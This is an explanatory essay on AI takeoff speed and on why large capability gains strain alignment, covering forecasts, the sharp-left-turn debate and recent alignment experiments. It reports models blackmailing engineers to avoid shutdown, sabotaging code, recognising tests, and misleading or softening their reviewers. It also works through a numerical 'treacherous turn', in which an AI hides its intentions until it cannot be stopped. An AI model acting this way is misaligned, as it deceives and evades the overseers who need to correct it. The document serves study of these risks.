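Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding events on which they disagreed enough to bet. One they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Christiano gave an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, which would move someone evenly split between them to two-thirds confidence in Yudkowsky. The bet was also about how fast one ability would improve, and both sides' theories allowed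 for surprises of that kind.

### A jump from a different kind of AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a more brain-like kind of AI could overtake language models, so their smooth progress may be irrelevant. A small group might develop it with few resources and almost no warning, and it could become superintelligent within about two years. At that point it could work things out far better than people can, though it would not know everything. Byrnes imagines it starting with no knowledge of cryptocurrency and surpassing the world's experts after a day of reading and trying out the code.

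One reader objected that game-playing programs overtook people quickly because a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing against itself. In most fields, the reader argued, an AI has to test its ideas in the world, which takes equipment and money, and people would notice. Byrnes agreed that an AI can't know what it has no way to find out, but said it could still learn much faster than any person.

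The best evidence for such a design is the human brain, which learns a wide range of skills from far less text than a language model reads. No one has built an AI that does the same, so the progress of language models and the money spent on them don't test the idea. If someone did build one, the chips already installed for language models would be a large hardware overhang. Language models might also help to find the new design. The jump would then come after AI had already changed the world a good deal, and both sides would have been partly right.

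### The record as of late 2026

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares the predictions that could be checked by then and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right that machine learning would arrive before computer copies of human brains, and right to dismiss Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements in one project would help others.

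Hanson was also closer than Yudkowsky on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Most major advances since 2012 have instead depended on far more computing power. Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains supports Yudkowsky a little. But even a training run well below 10^26 operations can take thousands of specialised chips working for months, which is more hardware than anyone has in a basement.

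Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. One commenter pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, because two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned. Ideas spread between companies more easily than learned knowledge does, and even ideas may now spread less. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, which suggests that Anthropic's methods would help competitors, as Hanson predicted. But keeping those methods secret meets one of the conditions he set for a runaway leader.

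The importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson. Another commenter conceded this point to him, partly because AI systems then mostly did not produce new knowledge. That reason no longer holds, because OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Reinforcement learning, which drives much of the progress in mathematics, also relies less on human examples. Both men described real features of how AI systems learn, but at different stages of training.

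The gradual side was most clearly right that AI would become widely useful long before it could improve itself without people. Larger training runs and human research produced most of the gains, and companies sold the results as they went. One comparison from the debate puts the yearly economic impact of general AI at between $10 million and $10 trillion before a fast takeoff, and higher than that before a slow one. Anthropic's revenue alone is already far above the lower figure. Revenue on that scale rules out an isolated team of ten people as the source of today's AI, but it is still well within the range for a fast takeoff.

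Mediocre self-improvement has also lasted longer than Yudkowsky expected. AI has probably been speeding up Anthropic's work noticeably for about a year without runaway growth in capability. Yudkowsky could reply that the runaway will start once the loop crosses a threshold it hasn't yet reached, and nothing so far tests that reply. World output has stayed on trend so far, as he predicted, but Christiano's view implies the same until AI does a much larger share of the world's work. Nothing has yet tested whether one project can leave all the others behind, either.

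### Current forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes a system that could make a better version of itself when told to, without further human help. Axios notes that such warnings also suit Anthropic's image as the responsible developer. An AI training its successor would not in itself be an intelligence explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better and the next improvement might need many more chips.

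Patel changed his mind in November 2026, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Clark could still be right about an AI training its successor in 2028 even if no explosion follows, as Erdil expects.

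Most such forecasts give dates and leave readers to infer the speed of the takeoff. In 2023, Tom Davidson, who later worked on the model of combined feedback loops, instead estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten.

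The earliest current dates leave little time for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2031, output would normally have to grow by an average of 19% a year from January 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow.

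## Why a large gain in capability makes alignment harder

Developers align a model by training it, testing how it behaves and correcting what they find. A large gain in capability could disrupt this process in four ways. The model may gain options it didn't have when developers tested it, and its skills may carry over to new situations better than its aims do. It may also pass flaws on to its successors, and people may have less time to find and fix those flaws. These arguments rest on different evidence and apply to different routes.

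### New options

In a context disaster, an AI that was beneficial while it was weak becomes harmful once it is smarter or has more options, although its goal has not changed. A common reason for optimism, summarised by the philosopher John Danaher, is that developers can test an AI in a restricted environment before releasing it, and a rigorous test should reveal whether it is safe. But Arbital's *Context disaster*, from a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment, argues that test results give statistical guarantees only about situations like those in the test, just as samples from one barrel of apples may suggest something about a different barrel but can't guarantee it.

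In Arbital's example, developers train an AI to make people smile. Suppose the AI always chooses whatever produces the most smiles. The numbers here are invented.

| What the AI can do | Action that produces most smiles | Smiles a day | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Give helpful answers | 60 | Good |
| Also control a simple robot | Tickle people | 80 | Annoying, but easy to notice |
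| Also obtain drugs and predict how people will react | Give people heroin | 500 | Disastrous |

The AI gave helpful answers only because it had no better way to produce smiles. If the developers forbid the tickling, the AI's goal will stay the same, and it will switch to another harmful action as soon as it can carry out one that produces more smiles than helpful answers do.

At the third level, the AI also has a reason to hide its intentions, because it can predict that the developers would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin. Suppose they would change it after two days, and the AI would produce 60 smiles a day from then on. Over 1,000 days, giving people heroin immediately would bring 2 × 500 + 998 × 60 = 60,880 smiles. Behaving well for 100 days, until nobody could stop it, and then giving people heroin would bring 100 × 60 + 900 × 500 = 456,000. This strategy is called a treacherous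 turn.

Arbital also gives a more formal definition, in which *U* is the AI's goal and *V* is the value of the outcome to people, with zero for never running the AI. In both cases, the developers at first expect the action that is best for *U* to have a positive *V*, but once the AI has more options, it expects its best action to have a negative *V*. In the simple case, the AI initially shares the developers' expectation, whereas in a treacherous turn it already expects a bad outcome for people. Researchers who could read an AI's expectations might therefore catch a treacherous turn in advance, but in the simple case they would find no bad intention.

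Having more options can lead to a better choice, even when their scores contain errors. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring option's lead over a typical option is then error, but the best-scoring of 10 options is still about 1.1 standard deviations better than average in true value, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is about 2.3 better. But a disaster requires an option whose score is enormously wrong, as with heroin, and a wider search is more likely to find one.

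The smile example also assumes an AI with one simple goal, but current models respond to many considerations. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that many goals are safe for a weak AI and dangerous for a very capable one. But it considers it a more urgent problem that developers cannot yet reliably give an AI any particular goal.

A mild version of the problem has already occurred with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains that their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But when researchers put the Claude 4 models into fictional scenarios as agents with tools, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Adding tools to the training conversations, even tools that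 were useless for the task, substantially reduced such behaviour. Giving the models new options had exposed a gap in their training, which the developers could narrow because they could still study and retrain the models.

### Whether skills carry over further than aims

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a much more abrupt failure, in which an AI becomes very good at fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and its apparent alignment fails at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn. It does not require recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

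The argument is that training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its aims. A false belief about physics will spoil almost any plan that depends on it, so many different training tasks push an AI towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects its aims, because an AI with an unintended aim can reason just as well. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training. For example, an AI that has learned to accept being switched off might stop accepting it after working out that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

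Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, including hunger and sexual desire. When people later became able to understand evolution, they did not make passing on their genes their goal, but kept these desires and invented contraception.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human capability jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Almost everything other animals learn is lost when they die, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of these, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already use most of their compute to train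 the model itself.

Pope also rejects the comparison of aims, because each person's brain learns its desires in its own surroundings. Nobody alive today learned their desires in the Stone Age and then moved to the modern world, so ancient and modern people are more like two separately trained models than one model in two settings.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining a historical case does not make it irrelevant, and that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. The objection is fair, but knowing the cause of the human jump still makes the analogy much weaker. Soares's point about what corrects beliefs and aims doesn't depend on evolution, so it needs a separate answer.

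Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to seriously interfere with any of the techniques. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback should still work on a model with a better balance of model size and training data. This comparison is good evidence that developers can keep using their methods on better models, but weaker evidence that a model's aims will hold in situations it wasn't trained for.

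Christiano replies that alignment does not have to survive a great leap, because he expects developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increases (*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, 2022). He prefers the analogy of animal breeding, in which people deliberately select the traits they want. If someone had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits throughout the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, those traits might break down only far beyond that range. But Christiano accepts part of Soares's premise, because he thinks an AI learns the consequences of its actions more robustly than it learns a general habit of being nice.

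AI training has another advantage over evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, but *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models learn early on, from human writing, what honesty and helpfulness mean. An AI can understand these concepts without caring about them, but it is more likely to adopt aims based on concepts it already has.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also sets out the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capability. It finds that the two sides partly assume different degrees of autonomy, which may explain some of their disagreement. Christiano's view fits a model that people keep testing and retraining, while Soares's fits an agent that learns by itself for months. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

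Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the prediction, as could AI systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the levels. The systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022, and their alignment has not suddenly collapsed, which is mild evidence against the prediction. But they improved most in mathematics and programming, where developers trained them heavily, so these gains do not show what would happen in fields far beyond their training.

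### How alignment training has generalised so far

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether alignment training carries over to different situations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
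|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked with far less data, although in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the final step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

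Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test scenarios, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a model without that training. A near-perfect score may therefore reflect narrow training, and developers then have one less test they can use to detect misbehavior.

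As a system's capability grows, its good aims also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in closely related tests, but that the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, documents about aligned AIs produced about the same scores as documents about misaligned ones. These results are discouraging for the method, but they also suggest that some harmful training material does less lasting damage than one might fear.

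The same alignment training can also have different results in different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. A developer who changes the earlier stages of training therefore can't assume that an alignment method that worked before will still work.

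*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found a few that worked unusually well. Frontier models acting as agents also still misbehave seriously. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

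More capable models are also harder to test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's 2025 tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes down, but this too may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could instead inspect the model's internal activity directly, which Anthropic's interpretability team is trying to make practical.

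None of these experiments reproduces the situation Soares has in mind, because they all involve models whose abilities people can still roughly compare with their own. A closer test would be to align a model, greatly increase its capability without further alignment training, and then check whether it still behaved well in unfamiliar situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

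### Errors passed on to successors

Once AI systems do most of the research, each generation helps train and test the next. A model might pass on a flaw by accident, for example by grading its successor's answers according to its own mistaken preferences. It might also do so deliberately. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could corrupt all later ones, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the development of successors.

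Even a small risk in each generation can add up. Suppose every new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody corrects and all later generations inherit. The chance that a flaw has appeared after *n* generations is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each generation carries a 1% risk, the risk over a year is about 4% with four generations and about 41% with a new generation every week. Speeding up the cycle therefore raises the yearly risk even if each step is as safe as before.

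The result is very different if people can correct inherited flaws. If each generation without a flaw has a chance ε of acquiring one, and each generation with a flaw has a chance *c* of losing it, the long-run share of flawed generations is ε/(ε + *c*). With ε at 1%, the share is about 5% if *c* is 20% and half if *c* is 1%. Small errors can also grow or shrink from one generation to the next. An error that grows by 10% each generation is 117 times as large after fifty generations, while one that shrinks by 10% each generation falls to half a percent of its original size.

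MIRI argues that an AI would have a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a version with another goal would usually do less to achieve the present one. That would make a misaligned AI harder to correct. But by the same reasoning, an AI that shared its developers' aims would want its successors to share them too. If no one knows how to give a model a chosen aim reliably, a misaligned AI may not know either, and its successor could end up with different aims again. The misaligned AI could still do a great deal of harm just by weakening its successor's safety training, which is much easier than instilling a particular goal.

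Even a well-meaning AI would have trouble checking a successor smarter than itself. It couldn't predict everything the successor would do, because an AI that could do so would already be as capable as the successor. It would have to rely on what it knew about the successor's aims and reasoning. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The strictest safeguard would be a proof that everything the successor proves is true. But Gödel showed that no consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If every designer insisted on such a proof, each generation would have to use a weaker proof system than the last. Developers test neural networks rather than prove them safe, so they avoid this obstacle. But testing has a similar problem, because the successor may find strategies that its designer would never think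 to test for. According to Arbital, an early AI may not understand all the consequences of changes to itself. Developers could reduce the difficulty by making each successor only slightly more capable than the system that checks it, but this would require more generations and more time.

### Less time to learn

Anthropic's experience with the Claude 4 models gives a rough idea of how long it takes to correct a problem. The first of these models came out in May 2025. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the blackmail tests, but this did little to improve its behaviour in other situations. The broader improvement began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, about six months after the first release. If capability had been growing ten times as fast, those six months would have brought about as much progress as five years at the old pace.

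Larger steps between models also leave fewer systems to learn from. If capability rises sixteenfold in four doublings, people can study three intermediate systems, but a single jump leaves none. Ord is concerned that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AIs.

MIRI expects many alignment problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so people will have to solve them on what it calls the first critical try, with little chance to recover from a mistake. Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed but thinks people can learn a great deal beforehand. For example, they can build small models that deceive their developers and study how to detect the deception. He worries that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this work in time.

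A slower pace wouldn't remove every difficulty. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find problems. A researcher who approves summaries for several years may no longer be able to recognise a flawed experiment. Human understanding therefore depends on people still doing some of the research, as well as on how fast AI improves. Ord mentions limits on monthly capability growth and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels as possible safeguards. Pauses would help most if people used them to study the systems they already had.

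### AI that does alignment research

AI can also speed up work on alignment. Christiano predicted in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can now roughly double the pace of AI research.

AI already does well on some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and responses to prompts designed to get round safety training. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and used the benchmark results to improve the method. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. These methods were also effective on a benchmark the agents had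 not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. Eight hours is a short time to develop a new method, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a human team could achieve in several months. But the results suggest that people no longer need to supply the ideas for this kind of problem.

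All ten problems have public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast them with tasks such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a person has to judge the answer and might miss the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also acknowledges that success in alignment research is very hard to measure, though some failures are easy to count.

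Christiano expects checking to be manageable, because in almost every field checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Experience with AI reviewers is mixed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers give a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. But AIs sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they have succeeded when they have not, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. AIs that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that make the review less critical.

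Human reviewers will have limits too. *Returning to ARC* observes that even people optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to fail once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen.

To see why checking matters, suppose AI makes capability research four times as fast. Half of alignment research has automatic checks and also becomes four times as fast, but the other half depends on human judgment and becomes only 1.5 times as fast. If both halves are necessary, alignment research as a whole becomes

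1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/1.5) ≈ 2.2 times

as fast. It has sped up a great deal, yet people would have completed about 45% less of it by the time AI reached any given level of capability. A developer could make up some of the difference by moving researchers and compute from capability to alignment, or by finding better ways to check the hard half.

### Which routes raise which problems

| Route | Main problems for alignment |
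|---|---|
| More computing for the same model | New options, because longer reasoning or more copies can find plans that earlier tests missed |
| Rewriting its own code or weights | Inherited errors, because an edit can remove a safeguard, and changes to the weights can alter aims |
| Automating AI research | All four: new options, skills that outrun aims, inherited errors and lost time |
| More chips and money | Skills that outrun aims, if a much larger training run produces a big jump |
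| Influence in the world | New options, even if the model stays the same |

More computing power or greater influence can make an agent more dangerous without changing its weights. A company that tests its agents only when it installs a new model would miss these increases in danger. The firm with the invoice-processing agent, for example, would need to test it again before giving it authority to make large payments.
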